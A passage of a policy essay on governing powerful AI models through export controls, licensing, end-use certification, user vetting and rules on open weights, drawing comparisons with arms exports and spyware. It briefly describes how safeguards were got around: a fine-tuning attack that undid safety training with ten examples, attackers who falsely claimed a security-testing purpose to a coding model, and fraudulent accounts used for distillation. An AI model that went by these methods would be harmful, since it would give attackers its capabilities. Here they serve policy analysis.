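Hoefer finds a policy question behind the factual one. Officials could control a model only when it lets an adversary do something that other available tools don't, or they could control any model with a dangerous ability, however many others have it. Anthropic's defence depends on the first approach. If Kimi K2.7 can find the same flaws, taking Fable away from a foreign hacker achieves very little. The second approach is easier to administer because officials don't have to know what every other model can do. It also lets them act without waiting for proof until it is too late to take an ability back. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, so it could put almost all of them under control.

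The first approach seems mostly better, at least for hosted models. If officials later discover that Fable really was unique, they can still have it switched off, whereas they could not recall a missile design that had already left the country. The argument for acting early is stronger when an attacker could do irreversible damage in a few days.

Anthropic, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed a way to score bypasses that would make this sort of dispute easier to settle. A bypass would score higher if it gives users abilities well beyond those of existing tools, works for many kinds of attack, takes little skill to use, and is easy to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would presumably score low on added ability. A government could adopt such a scale and announce in advance which scores would lead to restrictions, though it would be wise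 not to let the developer do the scoring.

### Does answering a prompt release technology?

The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, showed that Commerce had relied partly on § 744.22 of the export regulations. That section concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Relying on it was odd, according to Harvard Law Review, because the order covered foreign nationals from all countries and Commerce did not explain what military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

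BIS probably chose § 744.22 for a technical reason. Its power to send "is informed" letters comes from rules about particular dangerous end uses, so it had to find one that could plausibly apply. BIS could sensibly use § 744.22 to make Anthropic get a licence before serving a Chinese intelligence unit, but it is much harder to see how the same rule covers a dentist in France. Commerce might argue that any account could be a front for such a unit without Anthropic being able to tell. But that is true of almost anything a company sells online, and accepting the argument would leave the rule's limit to certain countries with very little effect.

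Commerce also cited a law that lets it set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. This law fits an advanced model better, but export controls apply only if there has been an export.

The letter covered sending either model out of the United States and releasing it to a foreign national. The weights don't move when someone in Lagos asks Fable a question. If the user is a foreign national in Chicago, Commerce has to rely on the deemed export rule, which requires a release of technology or source code. But the user sees only an answer, not the model's weights, design or code.

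BIS's earlier statements make its position harder to defend. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS wrote in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is merely having potential access to technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Giving a foreigner a whole program as object code, the form that computers run, isn't a deemed export, so it would be strange if letting him ask a program questions were one.

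The government's best reply is that access to a model's answers amounts, over time, to access to the technology. Through distillation, a company could send a hosted model millions of questions and train its own model to imitate the replies. This argument is awkward for Anthropic, which has itself complained that foreign developers such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities in this way.

The argument has some force, but not enough for Commerce's purposes. A skilled programmer can sometimes work back from object code to something like the source code, yet BIS doesn't treat object code as a deemed export. Distillation produces a different model that behaves in some of the same ways, and doesn't recover the original weights. It also takes an enormous number of questions, so it is a much better reason to limit suspicious bulk use than to bar one foreign engineer from asking for help with a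 spreadsheet.

Harvard Law Review also considers law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that an individual answer might count as controlled technology. Suppose a Malaysian engineer asks a hosted model how to make a part for a uranium centrifuge, and the answer contains unpublished information necessary to make the part. The developer has clearly released that answer to him, much as if an employee had shown him a drawing. This theory fits the export rules better than any other, but it would control only certain answers, not the rest of the model. Commerce named the two models in its letter but did not identify any such answers.

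Anthropic could also have argued that Fable was exempt because the export rules don't cover software that is already widely available. Commerce had a release to control only if using Fable is the same as receiving its technology, and in that case Anthropic had been giving that technology to the general public for three days. This argument would not help with Mythos, which very few organisations could use.

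The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but using sanctions instead of export licensing to control an AI model would probably raise a different legal problem. Sanctions rest on a separate statute, which bars controls on "informational materials", and a chatbot's outputs may well count as such.

On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government in federal court in Washington, arguing that using a hosted model does not amount to a release. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and federal judges don't usually rule on an order that is no longer in force, so this case may never settle the question. A court can sometimes still hear such a case if the plaintiff shows that the government is likely to do the same thing again. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that by 1 July the administration had also extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which might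 help Legion show this.

Legion has the better case on the text of the rules. But the letter worked because Anthropic obeyed it the same day, and few companies would do otherwise. Civil fines can reach about $374,000 per violation, so a developer that kept serving foreign users could owe up to about $374 million if a court counted 1,000 answers as 1,000 exports. A developer might prefer to lose 18 days of sales even if it was fairly sure that Commerce was wrong.

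### China's draft controls

China has chosen not to restrict hosted access. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). They invited comments until 15 November.

The Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球* (荣, 2026) sets out the thresholds for large models. A model's core technology is restricted if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), or ranks among the world's top ten in ability. Restricted technology needs an export licence, while banned technology cannot be exported. The ban would cover models trained on China's most sensitive data and high-performing agents built mainly for defence, government or critical infrastructure.

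The 10²⁶ threshold is the one BIS used in 2025. Counting parameters is about as crude as counting operations, since a model with 1.9 trillion parameters may be more capable than one with 2.1 trillion. The ranking is meant to catch capable models that fall below the numerical thresholds, but it is harder to apply because an unchanged model can leave or enter the top ten when a competitor releases something better or withdraws a product.

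The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would barely affect the several open-weight models above the threshold of 2 trillion parameters. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max among the models above that size. The published versions of both would remain free to use. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above the threshold, but Baidu keeps the weights private, so the company would need a licence to transfer the technology. A developer that wants to publish new weights would get an automatic licence.

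Foreigners can keep using restricted models through websites, apps and APIs. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said in the state broadcaster's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (央视新闻, 2026) that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would meet that test. Running it on a Chinese company's own cloud abroad would too, but officials consider this less risky and would offer an automatic licence. The rule wouldn't apply to a small version that runs on the user's own device.

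Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance any deal to sell a listed technology, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign buyer take control of the company that owns it. The rule on foreign buyers is probably partly a response to the case of Manus, an AI company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese officials blocked the sale in April 2026. The ministry can also order registration in other cases by sending a notice, a power similar to BIS's power to send letters. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

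| | AI Diffusion Rule | June 2026 order | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a model under control | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | A letter naming it | 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten |
| Open-weight models | Exempt | Not covered, since both models were hosted | Exempt once public; automatic licence for new releases |
| Answering a foreign user's prompts | Not covered | Licence needed | Not covered |
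| Who gets easier terms | Companies based in 18 allied countries and territories | From 26 June, listed American organisations, for Mythos only | Chinese companies running models on their own clouds abroad |
| What became of it | Rescinded in May 2025 | Lifted on 30 June 2026 | Still a draft in October 2026, with registration in the meantime |

The Chinese approach is clearer and closer to traditional export law, because it controls the transfer of the technology itself. But it does not address the danger that worried American officials in June, because a foreign hacker could use a restricted Chinese model through its website without anyone exporting anything. The draft would mainly stop foreign companies from acquiring Chinese technology, rather than stop dangerous people from using it.

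### A licensing law written for AI

Even if judges accepted all of Commerce's arguments, export law would be a poor way to keep dangerous abilities from criminals, because it applies only to foreigners. Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality. If it had been able to, an American planning a cyberattack could lawfully have used the model throughout June. If officials think a model is too dangerous to release, they need a power that doesn't depend on the user's nationality.

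The executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary 30-day review of new models' cyber abilities and, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, disclaimed any licensing scheme. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement by letter. In an essay that month, Amodei had endorsed a more formal system, patterned on the Food and Drug Administration, with compulsory testing before release and government power to block unsafe models.

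Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His outline of a law for frontier developers includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. Export law could do almost none of this, since a company that trains a model in Texas and uses it there, with American staff, exports nothing. The Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models shows that some members of Congress are interested in such a power.

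David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Established developers can afford evaluators and lawyers, and they may welcome rules that keep smaller competitors out. Amodei runs one of the companies that would benefit, so the suspicion is reasonable. A threshold as high as 10²⁶ operations would reduce the problem, because anyone who can pay for that much computing can probably pay for an audit, but it wouldn't stop the largest companies from influencing the tests.

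Foreign competition is another common objection. The day after Anthropic shut down its models, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised that no government could cut customers off from it. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the release as a response to the order. Z.ai must have started building the model before then, but the order did help it market the model. They conclude that Washington should drop export controls on models and regulate developers at home, as China does. By the end of 2025, more than 700 Chinese models had passed a security assessment and completed official filing. This shows that an industry can grow quickly while needing approval before release. It is weaker evidence that officials can test quickly for catastrophic risks, because the Chinese reviews also enforce controls on content.

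Officials would also need to judge how much a new model adds to what adversaries can already do, and Hoefer doubts whether the agencies involved have the technical capacity. CAISI already tests frontier models, including with their safeguards removed, but no published standard ties its findings to any consequence. Reddie adds that no developer can make a model impossible to misuse. If a licence required perfect safeguards, nobody could get one, so the law would have to state how much weakness is acceptable. Congress could let an agency set that limit, but it should not let officials decide it informally over the phone.

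An official who can block a model can also use that power to punish a company. The ordinary export process offers some protection, because BIS must meet deadlines, give reasons for a refusal and allow appeals. A statute could copy those rules and add judicial review. It could also let officials act immediately in an emergency if they justify the decision within, say, two weeks. Anthropic asks for rules that apply equally to every frontier developer, which would also make it harder to single out one company.

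Licensing training is harder than licensing release. Officials can test a finished model before its release, but before training they would have to decide from the developer's plans, the amount of computing and the results of earlier models. They might refuse permission for a harmless model or approve one that turns out to have abilities nobody predicted. They would have better evidence if they could test unfinished versions and stop training partway through, but a developer might then spend hundreds of millions of dollars before finding out whether it would be allowed to finish.

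## Can end-use certification work for AI users?

End-use certification could work for a few thousand vetted users of a powerful hosted model, but it is a poor way to control who uses an ordinary chatbot. With weapons, a buyer's signed promise has mostly been useful where somebody later checked whether the buyer had kept it. A developer that hosts its model can check more easily than an arms exporter, because the requests pass through its own computers. But it has far more customers and knows very little about most of them.

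### What the buyer signs

The South African Government's *National Conventional Arms Control Act* (2002) sets out a typical end-use certificate. It must include the end user's name and address, a description of the items and their quantities, the intended use, and the buyer's promise not to pass the items on without South Africa's permission. The buyer also promises to send proof of delivery. Someone authorized by the importing country's government must issue the certificate.

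The template in *End User Certificate for Small Arms and Light Weapons*, from the European security organisation OSCE, also has a unique number and an expiry date, which make it harder to use one certificate for several shipments.

The United States uses a form called the DSP-83 for its most sensitive exports. If an American company sells machine guns to a Peruvian police force through an importer in Lima, all three have to sign the form, and the State Department won't issue a licence until it has it, according to the regulation's text on FindLaw. For agreements involving classified equipment, the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) also requires a foreign government representative to sign, or to give the same promise in a diplomatic note. If the police later sell the guns to a militia, the United States can refuse to supply them again, but it can't do much else to a foreign police force.

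A certificate can also be worthless from the start. Small Arms Survey's *Who's Buying?* (2008) reported that a trafficker could buy a blank certificate, already signed and stamped, from a corrupt official for as little as $200. Exporting governments often didn't check whether certificates were authentic. That price is old, and a call to the right ministry would expose many forgeries, but a genuine signature doesn't prove that what the certificate says is true.

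### What happens after delivery

The importing government can issue a delivery verification certificate to confirm that a shipment has arrived. Some exporting governments then send inspectors. Only the United States did so before 2012, according to *Post-shipment controls of SALW* (2022) by IANSA, a network that campaigns on small arms. Switzerland began in 2012, Germany in 2015, Spain in 2020 and Sweden in 2021. A German form that umwelt-online reproduces requires state buyers of small arms to accept inspections at any time.

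The State Department checks commercial arms exports through a programme called Blue Lantern. In the 2025 fiscal year it began more than 390 checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. Officials rated 27% of the closed cases unfavourable. That share was more than a third in 2024, according to the same law firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*, and 30% (67 of 226) in 2022, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report*.

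Officials use a watch list to choose some of their checks, so the sample probably contains a higher share of suspicious deals than American arms exports as a whole. The figures therefore don't show that a quarter of all exports go astray. The most common problem in 2025 was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 of the roughly 95 unfavourable cases. A company that ignores the embassy's questions gets an unfavourable result even if its rifles are where they should be. In 20 cases officials couldn't confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, which is more worrying.

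The regional figures need even more caution. The unfavourable share in South and Central Asia rose from about 17% to 50% in a year, while in sub-Saharan Africa it fell from 40% to 10%. South and Central Asia accounted for only 4% of the new checks, or about 16, so a few cases can change that region's rate a lot.

The watch list had about 295,000 names in 2025, and officials reviewed 173,514 possible matches against it. Even if every new check had started with a match, more than 99% of the matches would have led to no check. Screening by name produces many false alarms that officials have to clear by hand.

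### The Pentagon's checks

The Pentagon monitors weapons that the US government itself sells or gives to other governments, through a programme called Golden Sentry. Its officials must make at least one routine check in each country every quarter. They can do this during other business, for example by looking at some helicopters while visiting an airbase. Sensitive items, such as night-vision devices and certain missiles, get "enhanced" monitoring. DSCA, the Pentagon agency that oversees the programme, defines this as counting items by serial number and inspecting the buyer's storage sites.

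War makes it much harder to inventory weapons. In June 2023, inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion of specially monitored equipment in Ukraine, or 59% by value, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon watchdog raps delinquent tracking of over $1B in high-tech weapons* (2024). An overdue inventory doesn't mean that anybody stole the equipment. The Intercept (2025) reports that later reviews found marked improvement after the United States expanded its monitoring and added staff.

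Monitoring in Israel got worse instead. By November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44% of the specially monitored items there, down from 69% before the war in Gaza, according to *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Noury, 2025). Officials also could not track 42 deliveries containing more than four million munitions, largely because Israeli forces were already using them. Their use doesn't fully explain the 44% figure, which covers items that were available for inspection, according to Dayton Daily News.

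When officials do find a problem, they often fail to follow it up. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined a Pentagon list of 158 possible violations. In February 2025, 53 cases were still open, and the State Department had known about 23 of those for more than three years. One case involved a military vehicle that had allegedly gone to a terrorist organisation, and the State Department official responsible for the case could not remember it. While 12 of the incidents GAO studied were under investigation, US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved. Since 2019 the State Department has reported three violations to Congress.

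GAO also found in 2022 that the Pentagon did not design its checks to detect misuse. Counting the missiles left in a depot does not show what the army fired the others at. News reports or social media revealed twelve of the 158 incidents.

The Commerce Department has similar trouble with ordinary guns. Its officials carry out end-use checks alongside other duties. GAO recommended in a separate report on firearms that the department address staffing gaps and potential conflicts between those duties.

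Field investigators instead work backwards from the weapons they find. Between 2014 and 2017 Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, documented about 1,800 weapons and 41,000 rounds of ammunition from Islamic State forces in Iraq and Syria. One anti-tank weapon had gone from a factory in the European Union to the US Army, then to a group fighting in Syria, and then to Islamic State in Iraq within two months. The investigators concluded that the United States had passed on European weapons, breaking promises it made when it bought them. An annual inventory would probably have come too late to stop this, and the United States was not an obviously suspicious buyer.

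### Pegasus and its approved customers

Pegasus, the NSO Group spyware behind WhatsApp's lawsuit, is the closest software case. It can take over a phone, read its messages and switch on its microphone, sometimes without the owner tapping anything. NSO needs an Israeli licence to export Pegasus and says it sells only to government agencies, which promise to use it against terrorism and serious crime. In 2021 the company reported that it had 60 customers in 40 countries and had turned down more than $300 million of business over human rights concerns.

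Some approved customers misused Pegasus anyway. In 2017 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found attempts to infect the phones of Mexican journalists, lawyers and supporters of a tax on sugary drinks. In 2021 Amnesty International tested 67 phones whose numbers appeared on a leaked list of possible targets, and found signs of infection or attempted infection on 37. As with Blue Lantern, these phones weren't a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all Pegasus targets were innocent.

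Screening customers by country would not have solved the problem. Poland, a democracy and EU member, used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022, according to its prosecutor general. Some were presumably real suspects, but the targets also included Krzysztof Brejza, an opposition politician who was running his party's election campaign.

In December 2021, a month after the United States put NSO on its Entity List, Israel rewrote its end-use certificate for technology such as NSO's spyware. Foreign governments now had to declare that they would use it only against terrorism and serious crime, and the certificate made clear that criticising a government was neither. This made it harder for a customer to claim it had misunderstood the limits, but it did not give Israel a good way to discover misuse, because the agency best placed to report misuse was the one using the spyware.

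NSO said it could not see whom its customers were watching, although it could demand their records if someone alleged misuse. Court papers in WhatsApp's lawsuit suggested the company was more closely involved. According to WhatsApp, a customer only had to enter a phone number, and NSO's system did the rest. NSO also acknowledged cutting off ten customers for abuse, which shows that it had some control and sometimes used it, but by then those customers had already had access to people's phones.

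WhatsApp won its case against NSO, and in October 2025 the judge also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp users. NSO had breached WhatsApp's terms of service, a contract that users accept when they sign up. So a developer's usage terms can matter in court, at least against an identifiable company with some money, though they are much less useful against an anonymous teenager.

### What AI developers ask of their users

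Almost everybody who signs up for a chatbot accepts terms that forbid uses such as making weapons or breaking into computers. This is a little like signing an end-use certificate, except that few people read the terms and no official countersigns them. Having accepted the terms is unlikely to stop someone who is planning a murder.

Developers have begun to impose stricter requirements on some customers. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations that want to use certain models in their own software to have someone verify their identity with a government-issued ID. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by companies from countries it doesn't serve, such as China. BIS introduced a similar ownership test that month, based on its Entity List, but later suspended it.

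An attacker can get past an identity check by borrowing or stealing a document, or by paying somebody else to open an account. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. A genuine document may also lack the information the developer needs. A driving licence, for instance, usually doesn't show citizenship, and Anthropic had to switch off two models in June because it couldn't screen users by nationality.

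Checking a user's identity also doesn't establish what the user wants to do. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group, which it believes was working for the Chinese state, using its coding tool to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. The attackers had told the model that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defences. Anthropic eventually identified this false statement of end use from the pattern of activity and banned the accounts, but a few of the attacks had already succeeded.

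Bans work better when the developer knows whom it has banned. An identity check might have stopped the Tumbler Ridge attacker from opening a second ChatGPT account, or at least forced her to borrow someone else's ID.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is closer to arms certification because it starts with few customers. Its partners, which include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, use Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in computer systems so that defenders can fix them. A company like Microsoft would risk its reputation by misusing the model, and Anthropic knows whom to contact if something looks wrong.

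But even if Anthropic grants access to a respectable company, a disgruntled employee or a thief with a stolen password could misuse that access. Arms inspectors face a similar risk, so they check the locks on a storeroom as well as the serial numbers of the weapons inside. A vetted-access programme should likewise check who in the organisation can log in and how quickly it revokes access when people leave.

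Resale is harder to handle because many businesses build products on another company's model, so the developer may see a request from a tutoring app without knowing which pupil sent it. The developer could require the app's owner to screen users, keep records and cut off offenders. Certain Commerce Department licences for selling chips to China already impose a similar requirement. The exporter must make the buyer vet its own customers, so that nobody on a prohibited list or with ties to a foreign military can use the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). But each company in such a chain has to trust the next to be honest.

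### Certification for computing power

In November 2026 BIS applied this kind of customer check to data centres around the world. Before then, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could rent them abroad. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

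The new rule controls the export of chips according to how the data centre will use them, rather than treating remote access itself as an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places count too. BIS decides applications case by case.

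Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

Suppose an American company is selling 5,000 H100s to a data centre in Norway. The seller has to ask who will use the chips, so the data centre has to ask its customers who their owners are. One customer is a games studio in London whose parent company is in Shanghai. The seller needs a licence if the data centre plans to supply the studio with 1,000 of the chips, but not if it plans to supply 300 and has no other customers of this kind.

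If the data centre starts supplying such customers above the threshold after delivery, it needs a licence itself, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get one or, BIS says, "face future export restrictions". BIS expects "robust due diligence" from exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories, including checks on indirect ownership. Because of the risk of diversion, it also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to an American company and the exporter reports the sale.

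Certification suits computing power better than chatbot accounts. There are far fewer data centres than chatbot users, each data centre has an address, and an inspector can count its chips. A customer who rents 1,000 chips also pays a very large bill, so the data centre's operator has a good reason to know who the customer is.

The rule still leaves some gaps. It adds together the computing in data centres that operate as one system, so a Chinese company might avoid the rule by renting 300 chips from each of five unconnected operators. Splitting the work this way would slow the training of a large model but would matter less for running many copies of a small one. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social network shows each person, but the same chips can train a language model. Unless a data centre inspected a customer's work, it would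 have to rely on the customer's assurance that it was only recommending videos.

BIS also learns little from the rule about what a permitted customer does, and like other export rules, it doesn't restrict Americans at home. Congress may go further with the Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would let BIS directly regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items. Depending on its final wording, the bill might also give Commerce a better legal basis for orders like the one it sent to Anthropic in June.

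### How many innocent people would a filter flag?

Checking individual users is much harder because so few of them are attackers. Suppose a hosted chatbot has 100 million users, and 1,000 of them are trying to carry out a serious cyberattack. The developer runs a filter that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

The filter finds 900 attackers. It also flags 99,999 of the 99,999,000 innocent users, or about 111 for every attacker it finds. The general formula is

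innocent people flagged per attacker found = (false alarm rate × innocent users) ÷ (detection rate × attackers)

If there were only 100 attackers, the filter would be just as accurate but would flag about 1,111 innocent people for each attacker it found. This is why a filter that does very well in a laboratory, where perhaps half the test cases are attacks, can be disappointing in use.

Human reviewers would help a lot. Suppose they clear 95% of the innocent users the filter flagged and keep 90% of the attackers flagged. About 5,000 innocent people and 810 attackers would still be flagged, or roughly six innocent people per attacker. If each case takes 20 minutes, the developer needs about 21 full-time reviewers, which a company with 100 million users can easily afford. But the filter and reviewers together would miss 190 attackers, compared with 100 for the filter alone.

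Suppose the developer offers a stronger model only to people who apply for it. It gets 20,000 applicants, 200 of whom are attackers. It checks their identities, employers and reasons, catches 90% of the attackers, and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest applicants.

| | Chatbot, filter only | Chatbot, filter and reviewers | Application for a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People screened | 100 million | 100 million | 20,000 |
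| Attackers among them | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Attackers found | 900 | 810 | 180 |
| Innocent people flagged or refused | 99,999 | About 5,000 | 990 |
| Innocent people per attacker found | 111 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Attackers missed | 100 | 190 | 20 |

The application check wrongly flags innocent people at 50 times the rate of the chatbot's filter, but it raises far fewer false alarms for each attacker it finds because attackers are a much larger share of the people it screens. If the developer used the same check on every chatbot user, it would wrongly refuse about 5 million people, or more than 5,500 for each attacker it found.

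These numbers are invented, and the share of attackers among applicants is the least certain. Many attackers would never apply to a programme that required a passport. If only 20 applied, the developer would catch 18 of them and refuse 999 honest people, about 56 for each attacker caught. The ratio would look ten times worse, even though the check might have deterred another 180 attackers. So a developer should not judge a vetting programme only by how many attackers it catches.

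False alarms also accumulate with repeated screening. If the chatbot's filter runs once a month and its errors are independent, about 1.2 million innocent users will have at least one false alarm in a year. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as security researchers and crime novelists, so fewer people would be affected but the burden on each would be heavier.

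How much harm a wrongly flagged request causes depends on what the developer does next. Anthropic deliberately sets Fable's filters to block cybersecurity requests unless they look clearly safe, which means blocking many that are probably harmless. An older model answers those requests instead, so a programmer fixing a bug loses very little. The same error rate would be intolerable if the filter automatically closed accounts or sent users' names to the police.

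### Privacy and exclusion

A developer can monitor misuse much better than any arms inspector can. The Pentagon struggled to count missiles in Israel, while a developer can search the requests from every account on its own servers, unless it has promised a customer not to keep them. If it sees a user looking for a weakness in a hospital's computers, it may also be able to stop the attack before any harm occurs, whereas an inspector checking a depot can only find that weapons are already missing.

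The same visibility is a serious intrusion for everyone else. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and violent husbands, and many would ask less if they had to show a passport first. Collecting documents also creates a target for thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users, who had sent them mainly to appeal decisions about their age.

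A developer could reduce this risk by letting another company check the document and confirm, without passing on a name, that the user was a real person whom the developer had not already banned. The checking company would store the name separately and release it only under a court order. This would slow an urgent investigation a little, and the checking company could suffer a break-in too. But the delay seems well worth it, because a thief who stole the conversations would not automatically learn who wrote them.

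Exclusion is harder to fix. The organisations that pass vetting most easily are large, well known and often American. In June, Commerce restored access to Mythos for a list of American organisations while their foreign counterparts had to wait. A volunteer in Nairobi who maintains software that banks rely on may need the model as much as a bank does, but she has no compliance department and perhaps no employer. If defenders like her can't get the best tools, the software they maintain will be easier to attack. Universities or national cybersecurity agencies could vouch for such people, although developers would then have to trust those institutions' judgement, much as arms exporters trust a foreign ministry's certification.

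Developers should also explain their refusals and allow a reply, as BIS must when it refuses a licence. A chatbot company may send a wrongly banned user only a standard email. It can't reveal exactly how its filter works without helping attackers, but it could have a second person review the case. This would cost very little for the 5,000 or so wrongly flagged users in the example with reviewers.

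Compulsory identity checks do not seem worthwhile for ordinary chatbot use, since they would burden 100 million people to inconvenience 1,000. The argument for checks is much stronger when an ability could help somebody do great damage and few people need it. For example, a developer could let anyone ask about computer security, require an identity check before the model will search a large program for weaknesses, and allow only organisations it has vetted and continues to monitor to have the model write working attacks.

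## What happens when model weights are published?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most of the controls described so far stop working, because they depend on a seller who knows the buyer and can cut off supply. A government can still act before publication. But US export rules mostly exempt published information, and the First Amendment may limit Congress's power to change that.

The website that distributes the weights may record who downloaded them, but any of those people can pass on copies. Nobody signs an end-use certificate, and there is no account to close if a user turns out to be planning a murder. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall the model either. A carmaker can write to owners about faulty brakes, and most owners will want the repair, but someone who downloaded a model because it helps with bombs won't install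 the safer version.

Removing a model's safeguards costs very little. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of a hosted OpenAI model with only ten examples, for less than $0.20, through the company's own fine-tuning service. The attack also worked on Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Hosting a model therefore doesn't remove the danger, but OpenAI could start inspecting the examples that customers upload, whereas Meta could do nothing about the copies of Llama 2 already on other people's computers.

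### What export law treats as published

BIS's export rules do not cover unclassified technology or software that is "published", meaning that it is available to the public with no restrictions on sharing it further. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, it is enough to post something on a public website, put it in an open library, or present it at a conference that anyone interested can attend. An American engineer can therefore publish a textbook on jet engines under these rules, even if people in China will read it.

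The AI Diffusion Rule also exempted open-weight models. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the exemption gave developers in countries facing restrictions a reason to publish their weights, because publication took a model out of American control.

Because weights count as published only if recipients may share them freely, export law places the fewest restrictions on developers that take the least care over who receives their models. If a cautious developer gives its weights only to registered researchers and forbids them to share copies, the weights are not published and the export rules still apply. If the developer instead posts the same file for everybody, including a military laboratory in China, the rules no longer apply.

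BIS has made two exceptions. Published encryption software stays under the export rules unless its source code meets further conditions. The rules also apply to files posted online that are ready for a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to produce a gun.

### The printable pistol

The exception for guns grew out of a long legal dispute with Defense Distributed, a Texas company that published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. In 2013 the State Department told the company to take the files down because posting them might be an unlicensed export. The company sued, and in 2018 the government settled and agreed to let it publish the files. Several states then persuaded a federal judge in Seattle to block the change.

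In January 2020 the government tried again by moving the files to Commerce's list, and BIS wrote the exception so that posting them would still need a licence. Another injunction kept the files under the State Department's control until an appeals court overturned it. The transfer took full effect on 26 May 2021, according to the State Department. Posting a gun file now counts as releasing it to every country, as International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate, BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021) explains.

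The exception is narrow. It covers files for a whole gun or for its frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism, but not printed books of drawings or files for a magazine. Mondaq notes that it also doesn't stop Americans from sharing gun files with each other inside the United States. It came too late for the copies already in circulation. The company says people downloaded its files millions of times, and 3D Printing Industry's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security imposes EAR restrictions* found that gun files seemed as common as ever on file-sharing sites.

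The law has changed how the company itself behaves. Since 2020 it has screened its website's visitors and refused to send files to anyone outside the United States. It also refuses people in New Jersey who have no federal gun licence, because in 2018 the state made it a crime to give them code for printing guns, magazines or gun parts. The law can therefore make a publisher restrict who gets its files if the publisher can be identified and located, but it has much less effect on a stranger who reposts them.

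Defense Distributed challenged New Jersey's law as censorship. The Third Circuit ruled against the company in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) but did not decide whether its files are speech. The company had not explained what each file did or what it communicated, and it had turned down a chance to add this. In August it asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and the docket in *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows no decision yet.

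### When is computer code speech?

The same argument began in the 1990s, when the US government treated encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle, and the State Department refused him permission to publish the source code or his academic paper about it.

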